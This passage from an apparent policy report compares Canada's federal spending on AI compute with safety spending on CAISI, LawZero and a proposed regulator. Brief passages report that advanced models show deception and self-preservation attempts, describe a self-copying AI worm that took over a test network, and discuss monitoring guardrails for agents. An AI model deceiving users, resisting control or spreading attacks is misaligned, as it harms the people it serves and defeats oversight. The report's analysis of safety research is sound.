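| CAISI, LawZero and the new regulator | 426.3 | 6.6 to 1 |

The order of the table makes LawZero seem to matter far more than the regulator. LawZero's funding is added to CAISI's before the regulator's is, and whichever sum is added first makes the bigger difference because the total is smaller at that point.

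### What LawZero is building

*The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) reports that Bengio started the work that became LawZero in spring 2024, after deciding that public warnings about AI were not enough. The laboratory grew out of Mila, launched in June 2025 and had about 40 staff by July 2026. LawZero says it was founded in response to evidence that the most advanced models are developing dangerous behaviour, including deception and attempts to preserve themselves.

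LawZero's main project is Scientist AI. Commercial chatbots learn largely by imitating what people write, and people flatter, persuade and lie. Bengio and his colleagues want to train a model on statements known to be true or false, so that it learns to judge what is true and has no reason to please the user. The model would also have no goals of its own. In *ALL IN 2026*, Fortin (2026) described it as an AI that reasons and gives results based on evidence, unlike systems that act independently to achieve an objective.

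The immediate aim is for Scientist AI to serve as a guardrail for other companies' AI agents. For example, if an agent that manages a firm's accounts proposed deleting some records, Scientist AI would estimate the chance that the deletion would cause harm, and the system would block it if the chance was too high. Bengio wants a guardrail with no goals of its own because one with goals might have a reason to let a harmful action through.

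In July 2026, LawZero published a mathematical framework for the design in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* and presented it as a formal safety case. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe under stated assumptions. Even if the argument is valid, the finished model may not meet those assumptions, so the safety case is a reason to fund the work but not proof that the product will be safe.

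LawZero has not settled on a product. Catherine Saine, its vice-president of development and operations, told Patriquin that LawZero might add its methods to the models of companies such as Cohere, or eventually offer an alternative to ChatGPT.

### The C$150 million

In February 2026, the federal government signed a letter of intent to support LawZero (Hemmadi, 2026, *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand*). Evan Solomon, the AI minister, said Canada would be a "meaningful backer", but LawZero could not yet say how much it was seeking.

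Solomon and Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, announced the funding on 16 September at ALL IN, an AI conference in Montreal. Canada is contributing C$150 million and Germany €100 million (Yoon, 2026, *Canada is investing $150M to make AI safer. Will it work?*). The headline figure of C$300 million combines the two. Adding all of it to CAISI's money would give a ratio of 7 to 1, but about half is German money and doesn't belong in a comparison of Canadian federal spending.

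LawZero (2026) described the money as a commitment of up to C$300 million. Riehl (2026) reports in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* that LawZero plans to spend it on a larger research team, an office in Berlin and computing infrastructure, some of it in Canada through a partnership with the Canadian data centre companies Hypertec and 5C.

It is unclear whether Canada's C$150 million share of LawZero's funding is new money. It does not appear to be part of AI for All, the June strategy, because at most about C$60 million of the strategy's costed measures is left after subtracting the money for compute, business, health, CAISI and the national institutes. It could still come from an older ISED programme. If it came out of the compute budget, the compute total would fall to C$2,675.6 million, and the ratio with LawZero included would be 10.7 to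 1 instead of 11.3 to 1. The source of the money therefore has little effect on the ratio. A bigger risk is counting the money twice if a later budget document lists LawZero's funding as a new measure.

The grant's conditions are also unclear. LawZero says it became a non-profit to protect itself from market and government pressure. Before the September announcement, it had known donations of a little more than US$35 million, according to The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*. The two governments will probably become its largest funders by far. The agreement could, for example, require LawZero to publish its results or let CAISI use Scientist AI in its tests. Either condition would make the grant more valuable to the public than a subsidy for one laboratory's product.

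### Whether to count LawZero

The case for counting LawZero is fairly strong. Its stated purpose is to make AI safe, and its work overlaps with research that CAISI already funds. One of CAISI's first C$100,000 grants went to Bengio for a project that could help monitor AI agents. It would be odd to count that grant as safety spending and leave out C$150 million for closely related work by the same researcher.

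LawZero trains AI models and hopes to turn them into products. Solomon said the investment would strengthen "Canada's sovereign AI capacity", which is also how the government describes its compute spending. Patriquin noted that Solomon had mentioned LawZero alongside Cohere, a commercial developer. If Scientist AI became a rival to ChatGPT, the C$150 million would look in hindsight like industrial policy as well as safety research.

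Funding LawZero also differs from funding a safety institute. Most of CAISI's research grants are small and cover many subjects, while LawZero receives a large amount for one approach. If that approach fails, Canada may gain little beyond trained researchers and some published results. Even if it succeeds, that would not by itself give the government its own team to test companies' models.

A total for safety research should still include LawZero, even though its research may fail, and a commercial use would not make that research less relevant to safety. But a writer who uses the 11 to 1 ratio should say that most of the safety money in it goes to a single outside laboratory.

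### LawZero's own compute

LawZero will spend some of its money on compute. In July, its executive director, Sam Ramadori, told Patriquin that he was seeking federal support partly to pay for it. Neither the total for compute nor Canada's share of it is clear. If Germany pays for the Berlin office, a disproportionate share of Canada's money may go to compute.

Staff costs give a rough idea of how large the compute bill could be. LawZero hoped to have 100 employees by mid-2027. At the illustrative C$200,000 a person per year used earlier, they would cost C$100 million over five years, leaving C$200 million of the joint funding for computing and everything else. But Ramadori expected to employ well over 300 people eventually, and at that size salaries alone would use up all C$300 million in five years.

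LawZero's chips count as safety spending if money is classified by its purpose, because they are for safety research, and as compute spending if it is classified by what it buys. Both methods are reasonable. The table applies the second to different hypothetical shares of Canada's C$150 million.

| Share of the C$150 million spent on compute | Compute, C$ million | Safety, C$ million | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
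| None | 2,825.6 | 250 | 11 to 1 |
| A quarter | 2,863.1 | 212.5 | 13 to 1 |
| Half | 2,900.6 | 175 | 17 to 1 |
| Three-quarters | 2,938.1 | 137.5 | 21 to 1 |

Classifying spending by its purpose is better for comparing priorities. A safety laboratory that needs chips is still doing safety research, and CAISI's alignment grants also come with computing time. By the same rule, any time that safety researchers get on the public supercomputer should also count as safety spending. Whichever method a writer chooses, LawZero's chips should be counted only once.

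Including LawZero changes the ratio of awards even more. The ratio is about 20 to 1 without LawZero, but falls to 3 to 1 if its C$150 million counts as an award because it has a named recipient. The ratio would probably rise again, since awarding the supercomputer's original C$705 million would bring it to 7 to 1.

### A commissioner without a law

The C$5.1 million in Budget 2024 for the Office of the AI and Data Commissioner depended on the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which the government introduced in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27. The Act would have governed how private companies design, develop and use AI, focusing on the systems that most affect health, safety and human rights.

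The bill was still in committee when Trudeau prorogued Parliament on 6 January 2025, which ended all unfinished government bills. As McCarthy Tétrault explained, the Act would have created the commissioner. There was therefore no office to receive the C$5.1 million for 2025–26, a fiscal year that began almost three months after the bill lapsed.

The government therefore almost certainly did not spend the money on enforcing the Act. It is harder to establish where the money went instead. Departments generally lose money they don't use by the end of the year, apart from a limited amount they can carry forward, but ISED could have used it for something else. The Public Accounts may never show this because they combine ISED's operating costs into one total.

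The C$5.1 million belongs in a comparison of what the government promised in April 2024, because it was then a real plan to regulate AI, but not in a current total. Including it would lower the broadest ratio only slightly, from 6.63 to 1 to 6.55 to 1, but the case shows that money for a regulator can come to nothing when the law behind it fails.

### The new regulator

The same risk applies to a much larger sum, the C$176.3 million over five years that the government proposed in Budget 2026 for a Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission (Cole, 2026, *Ottawa earmarks $176 million to establish online super regulator*). The commission would implement the Safe Social Media Act, which covers harms on social media and chatbot platforms. Under a separate bill, C-36, it would also take over responsibility for private-sector privacy from the Privacy Commissioner. Parliament had not passed Bill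 C-36 when the budget came out, and the government had earlier estimated that setting up the commission could take up to 18 months.

Unlike CAISI, the commission could issue binding orders to chatbot companies, compel audits, and fine a company up to C$10 million or 3 per cent of its global revenue, whichever is higher.

CAISI and the commission would also deal with some of the same harms. CAISI's first grants funded a tool to detect foreign interference and research on stopping models from memorising private information, according to infonews.ca's *Safety institute announces research projects as global focus shifts to AI adoption*. A reader who counts those grants as safety spending can't exclude the commission simply because it deals with privacy or online harm.

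The better objection to counting the commission is that most of its work will probably have little to do with AI models. Privacy law applies to a shop's customer list as well as to a chatbot's training data, and much of the harm on social media comes from other users. The Government of Canada listed online safety and privacy separately from the safe and responsible use of AI in the introduction to its budget chapter on safety. Bill C-27 also contained a new private-sector privacy law, so the commission partly succeeds the half of that bill that was not about AI.

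Some of the C$176.3 million may replace existing spending, since the commission would take over work that the Privacy Commissioner already does. Critics also doubt that the commission will make people safer. Cole reported concerns about its broad mandate, its ability to deliver on age verification, and the risk of more digital surveillance.

Counting only the part of the commission's funding that deals with AI would be more accurate, but the budget gave few details about the commission's rollout, so any share for chatbots is a guess. If the share were a tenth, or C$17.6 million, the ratio with CAISI and LawZero would be 10.6 to 1. A quarter would give 9.6 to 1. Both are closer to the 11 to 1 for research alone than to the 6.6 to 1 with the whole commission included. Until the government publishes a breakdown, it makes more sense to mention the commission beside the ratio than to include it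 in the calculation.

### Broadening the other side

Each definition so far has counted more spending as safety without changing what counts as compute, which can only lower the ratio of compute to safety spending. If safety includes federal support for an outside laboratory, a fair comparison might also include federal support for companies that build more capable AI on the compute side.

The largest example is Cohere, in which the government committed on 29 October 2026 to buying a stake of up to C$1.6 billion alongside private investors including NVIDIA and Bell, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026). The compute total excludes this stake because it is an investment in a developer as a whole, although Cohere may well spend much of the money on compute, as LawZero will.

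| What counts as safety | Compute alone | Compute and the Cohere stake |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | 28 to 1 | 44 to 1 |
| CAISI and LawZero | 11 to 1 | 18 to 1 |
| CAISI, LawZero and the new regulator | 6.6 to 1 | 10 to 1 |

The ratios in the last column compare safety spending with spending on AI development in general, so they are not ratios of compute to safety. They also combine grants with an investment. The government will own shares in Cohere that it could later sell, so it could end up making money or losing as much as the full C$1.6 billion.

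## How Canadian commentators and the government read the split

Few Canadian commentators have compared CAISI's funding with spending on compute. Many more have criticised the government for regulating AI too little. The government presents safety spending as a way to make Canadians trust AI enough to use it, so in its account safety and growth do not compete.

Manjengwa (2026) made the clearest direct comparison eight days after the release of AI for All. In *Six key takeaways from Canada's AI strategy*, she calculated that CAISI's new C$50 million was roughly 2 per cent of the package and wrote that the number "should give us pause". She leads AI education at Mila, which receives money from the strategy, though she was giving her own opinion.

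People who discussed both sums in 2024 disagreed about them. CIFAR, which now runs CAISI's grants, was pleased with both, according to *Federal government announces support for AI priorities* (Rutka, 2024). Duncan Cass-Beggs of the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank in Waterloo, Ontario, also welcomed both in *A Welcome Voice for Canada on the Future of AI* (2024), but wrote that CAISI would need a clear mandate and a government committed to acting on its research. Geist (2024) criticised both in *AI Spending is Not an AI Strategy*. The Audit, a newsletter, listed the two sums in *When AI Investments Make No Sense* and asked whether Canada could realistically compete in AI, or should want to.

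Manjengwa, Cass-Beggs and Geist did not propose moving money from compute to CAISI. Even among people who compare the two sums, the dispute is mostly about whether each is the right size and comes with the right rules.

### The case that safety is underfunded

Manjengwa argues from incentives. Companies can make money from data centres, start-ups and training, so they have reasons to pay for them. She calls safety a public good, the one thing that perhaps only government will fund. Economists define a public good as something people can use without paying for it and without leaving less for others. For example, a company that develops and publishes a method for testing AI agents bears the whole cost while its rivals get the method free, so companies tend to spend too little on such work.

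That is a good reason for public funding, but it isn't a guide to how much a government should spend. A finance minister in a small country like Canada could also use the same argument to leave the work to larger allies, since Canada can read Britain's published safety research for free. Philanthropists and AI companies also already pay for some safety research.

Her example of the danger is a computer worm that researchers at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute described two days before the strategy came out. The worm runs on a free AI model that anyone can download and no company can switch off. It uses the model to study each target, write an attack for it and copy itself. In a week it took over nearly three-quarters of a test network. Some of the flaws it exploited became public only after the model's training data ended, so the model could not have memorised them.

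Manjengwa also pointed out that Germany had just announced an AI security institute, and that Britain launched its own with £100 million, or about C$170 million. That is more than three times the C$50 million in AI for All, but 1.7 times CAISI's total of C$100 million across two announcements. Per person, Britain's launch funding comes to about C$2.50 and CAISI's total to about C$2.40. The per-person comparison is imperfect because a team that tests advanced models needs a certain number of specialists whatever the country's population. Britain's figure also covers only the launch.

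CAISI's share of the package is an even weaker guide to what it needs. If the government had given CAISI C$170 million in June and changed nothing else, safety would still have been only about 7 per cent of the package.

Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, who runs the non-profit AI Governance and Safety Canada, made a similar complaint to a Commons committee in 2026. According to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #29 for Science and Research in the 45th Parliament*, he called CAISI a step in the right direction with "a very small budget". He did not compare that budget with compute spending. He pointed to the British institute as a model because it tests the most advanced AI systems.

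But Tessari L'Allié doubts that research can solve the problem in time. He told the committee that AI smarter than humans could arrive within 18 months, while research projects often take years. He therefore wanted governments to slow down or ban the most dangerous AI agents until safety research catches up. If he is right about the timing, a larger CAISI would still be useful but could not be the main protection.

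Yoshua Bengio called "substantial investment in AI safety research essential" when CAISI opened, according to Law360's *Canada launches new Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*. His statement was about the need for research in general and did not mention compute.

Evan Solomon, the AI minister, has answered such concerns by pointing to CAISI. On 5 February 2026, the Bloc Québécois MP Luc Thériault asked him whether he would recommend a pause in developing AI that could surpass people. Solomon replied that the government had invested C$50 million in CAISI and was working with Bengio, according to the House of Commons of Canada's *Evidence, Number 026* (2026). That sum covers five years, three of which were still to come. He did not say whether he supported a pause.

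The Senate of Canada's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that Senator Burey told Solomon that April that a Senate study had heard funding for research on trust and AI literacy was "meagre". He cited literacy courses and a voluntary code of conduct that 48 organisations had signed, but gave no figure for research. The government responded better in June, when it doubled CAISI's announced funding. ISED had already described the first C$50 million as an "initial investment", which left room for more.

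### The case for more compute

People who see compute as the main shortage often discuss it without mentioning safety. After Budget 2025, the technology lawyer Naïm Antaki argued that AI's success depends on access to computing power for both innovation and commercial use, according to Gowling WLG's *Canada's 2025 budget invests in AI infrastructure*. Nicolas Papernot, CAISI's research co-director, is an exception. He said the C$2 billion was barely keeping academics afloat.

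In *Question Period*, Hay also said that Canada was lagging in AI, but the senator asked how much of the 2024 compute money the government had used. If researchers are waiting for machines that the government has already promised to fund, announcing more money will not get them those machines sooner.

da Mota and Cass-Beggs questioned in 2024 whether Canada should try to compete on scale. They wrote that the next generation of general-purpose AI might cost tens of billions of dollars to develop, so Canada would probably not produce the next OpenAI. At C$20 billion for one system, the whole Compute Strategy would cover a tenth of the cost. They suggested that Canada could gain more from smaller, more reliable systems and from leading in safety research.

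Their argument weakens the case for racing to build the largest models, but not the case for public computers, which scientists and small firms need for much cheaper work. Cass-Beggs had asked for CAISI itself to have "privileged access" to Canadian computing capacity.

Some critics think Canada is buying the wrong kind of compute. *Canada Finally Has a National AI Strategy. Experts Hate It* (The Walrus, 2026) collects responses to AI for All. In it, the AI governance researcher Maroussia Lévesque called the compute plan "underwhelming" because it copied the American model of huge data centres. She preferred small, specialised AI models that run in local data centres and use less energy. Fenwick McKelvey of Concordia University objected that "sovereign" data centres would still run American software on American hardware.

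After Budget 2026, Osborne made a related complaint on behalf of the Canadian Shield Institute, which studies economic sovereignty. Osborne said that the government had promised 500 megawatts of sovereign compute without defining the term, and that Canada has a poor record of keeping the dominant American providers out of such programmes. Sean Mullin, a former prime ministerial adviser, considered the target reasonable.

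Solomon has had to defend the money for Cohere on the same grounds. At the February committee meeting, the Conservative MP Michael Cooper asked why C$240 million in public money had gone towards a data centre that the American company CoreWeave built and operates. Solomon answered that the government had invested in Cohere, a Canadian company with Canadian jobs and intellectual property, and that it does not tell companies how to do business. Manjengwa asked the government to name the jobs, research and intellectual property that Canada would get in return, and to report on them.

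Solomon also made the compute programme sound further along than it was. He told the committee that the government had "already funded" the C$700 million AI Compute Challenge, when the only known award from it had gone to Cohere. He said the government would be building a supercomputer that year, but by December it had not chosen a builder.

Industry responses to AI for All covered more than compute. BetaKit's *Is Canada's AI strategy a plan of action?* (2026) interpreted the spending as a plan for widespread commercial use of Canadian-controlled AI. In The Walrus, Sheldon Fernandez, the former chief executive of the AI company DarwinAI, praised the government's diagnosis but found the plan light on specifics. Only one of his company's dozen clients was Canadian, which he blamed on a risk-averse business culture. If Canadian AI companies lack customers, cheaper computing will be of limited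 help.

### Missing law and powers

Geist wrote in April 2024 that without legislation CAISI would have "no power or significant influence on global AI developments". He described it as something a government creates when it wants to be seen to act but is unsure what to do. He also thought C$5.1 million was far too little for the planned AI commissioner, since the Privacy Commissioner alone had estimated needing another C$25 million.

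After CAISI's funding doubled, Geist (2026) argued more narrowly in *AI for All, Details to Follow* that more money for the institute could not by itself solve problems such as automated hiring decisions or police use of AI. For example, CAISI could fund research proving that a hiring program discriminates against some applicants, but anyone the program rejected would still need a legal right to learn about the decision and challenge it.

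Several contributors to The Walrus agreed that the main gap was legal. They discussed the balance between protection and growth in general terms but did not compare the institute's funding with the compute spending. Blair Attard-Frost, a political scientist at the University of Alberta, pointed out that most of the proposed safeguards were voluntary and that the government would not be legally required to publish the findings of its safety investigations. The lawyer Cynthia Khoo counted one pillar of the strategy devoted to protection and five devoted to developing and adopting AI. Vass Bednar, who runs the Canadian Shield Institute, complained that Canada was treating governance as "the after care for adoption".

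CIPPIC, a technology law clinic at the University of Ottawa, welcomed the strategy's investment in compute and skills but called the strategy "legally thin".

The government replies that a general AI law is not the only way to regulate AI. Mark Schaan, a senior ISED official, told the ethics committee in February that existing regulators could handle much of the regulation in their own fields. The officials who approve medical devices, for instance, could learn to judge devices that use AI. Solomon has promised new privacy and online safety laws, and early in his term he said the previous government had "over-indexed" on regulation, Geist reported.

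Tessari L'Allié partly agreed with the government in January 2026, although he is far more worried about AI than Solomon appears to be. He told the ethics committee that rules for today's AI could soon be outdated, and that giving existing regulators more resources might protect people faster than new laws, according to the House of Commons of Canada's *Evidence, Number 024* (2026). At the later hearing, he also supported mandatory safety tests for high-risk systems, comparing them to the tests carmakers must carry out.

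Relying on existing regulators works best when a product clearly falls under one of them, as a heart monitor does. An AI agent that books travel, writes software and moves money could fall under several regulators or none.

### What CAISI could do with money and with powers

CAISI's dealings with OpenAI are a useful test of whether the institute needs legislation to support its work. After a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, news reports revealed that OpenAI had banned the shooter from ChatGPT months earlier without alerting Canadian authorities. About a dozen OpenAI employees had debated whether her messages pointed to real violence, according to the QOSHE column *After Tumbler Ridge, the Carney government needs to lead on AI regulation* (2026).

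Solomon called OpenAI to Ottawa and asked it to let CAISI examine its safety procedures. By 10 April, he said, the institute had access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" and was working on a report (Narcity, *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols*, 2026). Four days later he told the Senate that the government would "not rely simply on self-regulation" and would use CAISI's assessment to decide what rules to make.

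CAISI gained access to OpenAI's safety procedures without any legal power to demand it, which counts against Geist's prediction that it would have no influence. But the access came only after a mass shooting, public anger and a meeting between the minister and OpenAI's chief executive. A government can't count on that kind of pressure for routine inspections. Access to a company's safety procedures is also different from access to an unreleased model.

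Another exchange in the Senate that day showed how much access to a model depends on its developer. Senator Carignan asked whether Canada would get access to Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic was then sharing only with selected organisations so that they could find their own security flaws. Solomon had met Anthropic's leaders that morning and called the talks productive, but he would not say whether Canada would get access.

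The second C$50 million is partly for "transparent evaluations" of AI models, according to Digital Watch's *Canada expands AI strategy with safety measures*. At the illustrative C$200,000 a person a year, it could fund 50 more staff for five years. It could instead pay for about 300 grants of C$165,000, the size of CIFAR's alignment grants, if enough good researchers applied.

Whether those people would need legal powers depends on the task:

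| Task | What CAISI needs most | Would legal powers help? |
|---|---|---|
| Fund research | Money and qualified applicants | Hardly |
| Test models that anyone can download | Staff and computing time | Hardly |
| Test commercial models already on sale | Staff and paid access | Sometimes, if a company restricts testing |
| Test models before release, or inspect a company's safeguards | The company's cooperation | Yes, if the company refuses |
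| Make a company change or withdraw a product | Authority to issue orders | Yes |

More money would therefore help considerably with the first three tasks even if Parliament passed no more AI laws, but it would help little with the last two if a company refused to cooperate. Britain's institute, which Tessari L'Allié cites as the model, has had this problem with its voluntary agreements.

Commentators differ on who should hold any new powers. Tessari L'Allié wants CAISI to have more power so that it can do more than publish information. Cass-Beggs proposed a separate body inside government to turn the institute's research into policy. One advantage of separation is that companies may share more with researchers who can't fine them. The proposed digital safety regulator could enforce rules for chatbots, with CAISI as its technical adviser, but the government has not announced such an arrangement.

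The transparency law that Geist favours would make companies disclose where they use AI and which works they trained it on. That would help users, authors and researchers, but CAISI would still need permission to test an unreleased model.

### Safety as a way to build trust

The government argues that safety work makes people trust AI, and that people who trust AI are more likely to use it. ISED's briefing for Solomon calls safety "critical to building public trust" and trust "essential for successful AI adoption". The government's AI for All calls trust the strategy's "north star".

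Adoption is a large part of the plan. Manjengwa reported that about 12 per cent of Canadian businesses used AI to produce goods or services in 2025, and that the government wants 60 per cent to do so by 2034. Solomon told senators that Canadian AI companies need compute, customers, capital, trust and talent, which makes safety and compute both inputs to growth.

The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *Ottawa Pours Billions into AI to Plug Compute Gap* also argued that the smaller items in the 2024 package, for adopting AI and dealing with its harms, were central to getting the full benefit of the technology. On this view, a small safety budget could be a false economy, because expensive computers are worth less if people don't want what companies build with them.

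Critics object that the government is using trust to promote AI. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *Magnifica technologia* concluded that adoption is the strategy's real guiding principle, with trust as a means to it. Alissa Centivany of the Starling Centre and four colleagues wrote much the same in The Walrus. The government's documents largely support this interpretation, although a government can want both to encourage people to use AI and to protect them.

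The motive matters when the two goals conflict. Suppose CAISI tests a popular model and finds that it gives dangerous medical advice. Publishing the result would protect people but reduce their trust in AI, at least for a while. The motive could also affect which topics CAISI researches. Deepfakes and biased software worry people now, so progress on them might encourage adoption. Research on whether people could lose control of a future AI will do little to encourage adoption, but da Mota and Cass-Beggs wanted CAISI to put that kind of work first. CAISI's grants have so far covered both kinds of research.

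The first step of the argument also needs evidence. Solomon told neither the ethics committee nor the Senate how CAISI's work had affected public trust. Bednar thinks people trust things that are well regulated and work reliably. She gave the example of her plane to Ottawa, which she trusted without knowing anything about aviation. The Dais had likewise urged the government in 2025 to build trust through effective governance. If they are right, CAISI's research will increase trust mainly when companies or regulators use it to make products safer.

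Solomon also argues that "sovereignty is a form of safety". He told the ethics committee that sovereign data centres and companies were part of the government's plan to protect Canadians. Taken literally, this would mean that much of the compute money counts as safety spending, which would make the ratio between the two meaningless.

The claim is partly true. A computer under Canadian control can protect data from foreign courts. It can also keep running if another country cuts off access, which is why Tessari L'Allié supports domestic data centres. But a model that deceives its users will also do so on Canadian hardware, so owning the hardware doesn't replace testing the model.

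### The consultation and the polls

The government consulted the public for 30 days in autumn 2025 and received more than 11,000 responses. Research Money's *The Short Report* (2026) reports that the official summary emphasised a domestic market for Canadian AI, better access to capital, and sustainable growth over very rapid expansion. Those priorities fit the government's later spending on business and sovereignty better than they fit a large increase in CAISI's funding.

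The summary is weak evidence of what Canadians want, because people chose whether to respond and even a large number of such responses may not be representative. In a public letter, 160 academics, lawyers and organisations criticised the short deadline, the survey's leading language and its emphasis on business interests. Thériault, who read from the letter at the February committee meeting, added that some of the anonymous responses might have come from AI.

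ISED also used AI to analyse the responses. Solomon said this took eight days instead of eight to ten months, and that he and his staff had read all 28 reports from the expert task force themselves. Tessari L'Allié said his organisation's recommendations were largely missing from the summary, partly because they were one submission among 11,000. Geist also saw a gap between what the government heard and what it reported. The government has published the responses, so other researchers can check the summary against them.

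Polls are better evidence of public opinion, although the available ones cover AI in general. In The Walrus, Attard-Frost cited a 2026 Ipsos survey in which 67 per cent of Canadians felt nervous about AI and 26 per cent felt excited. In a 2025 survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, 34 per cent were willing to trust AI and 75 per cent expected the government to regulate it. Swensrude (2026), in *Amii gets share of federal funding in AI strategy*, reported that AI for All itself includes a finding that half of Canadians see AI as a threat to humanity.

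Attard-Frost gave neither the sample sizes nor the exact questions. Sample size probably matters less, because a random sample of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, far too small to explain a 41-point gap between nervous and excited respondents. Wording could matter more, since someone can feel nervous about AI and still use it every day, and "willing to trust AI" could refer to a spelling checker or a medical diagnosis.

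The results support both the government's view that low trust is a problem and its critics' view that the public expects regulation. They reveal little about public opinion on the split, because someone who fears AI might want more safety research, stricter laws or no new data centres at all. To measure that opinion, pollsters could tell respondents that the government has announced about C$2.8 billion for compute and C$100 million for CAISI, then ask whether it should spend more, less or the same on each.

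### Whose reading changed in 2026

Geist still thinks money cannot replace law, despite the extra C$50 million. He now considers it justifiable to drop a broad AI act like the European Union's and wants a transparency law instead. He has also qualified his doubts about compute, writing that sovereign infrastructure is "sovereignty theatre" without privacy law strong enough to block foreign demands for data.

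The Canadian Shield Institute's criticism changed more between June and November. In June, Bednar was most disappointed that Canada still had no modern privacy law. By the time Osborne wrote about Budget 2026, the government had introduced privacy and online harms bills and proposed C$176.3 million for a regulator to enforce them. Osborne called these important ambitions but thought the sums showed the prime minister's real priorities. She compared the regulator's funding with C$50 billion for the electricity grid and C$6.5 billion for forestry, and did not mention CAISI.

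CIGI's writers focused their criticism on CAISI's mandate in 2024. In 2026, after AI for All, CIGI's *Canada's AI Strategy Is Missing a Foreign Policy* accepted that the strategy's priorities were genuine but faulted it for overlooking international security. CIGI publishes many authors, so this doesn't show that anyone there changed their mind about CAISI's budget.

The government changed its position the most. Solomon began by complaining of too much emphasis on regulation, but about a year and a half after his appointment the government was asking Parliament to fund a regulator that could give chatbot companies binding orders. It had also doubled CAISI's announced funding. This partly addresses Tessari L'Allié's complaint about the institute's small budget, but the government has not given CAISI the power over companies that he also asked for.
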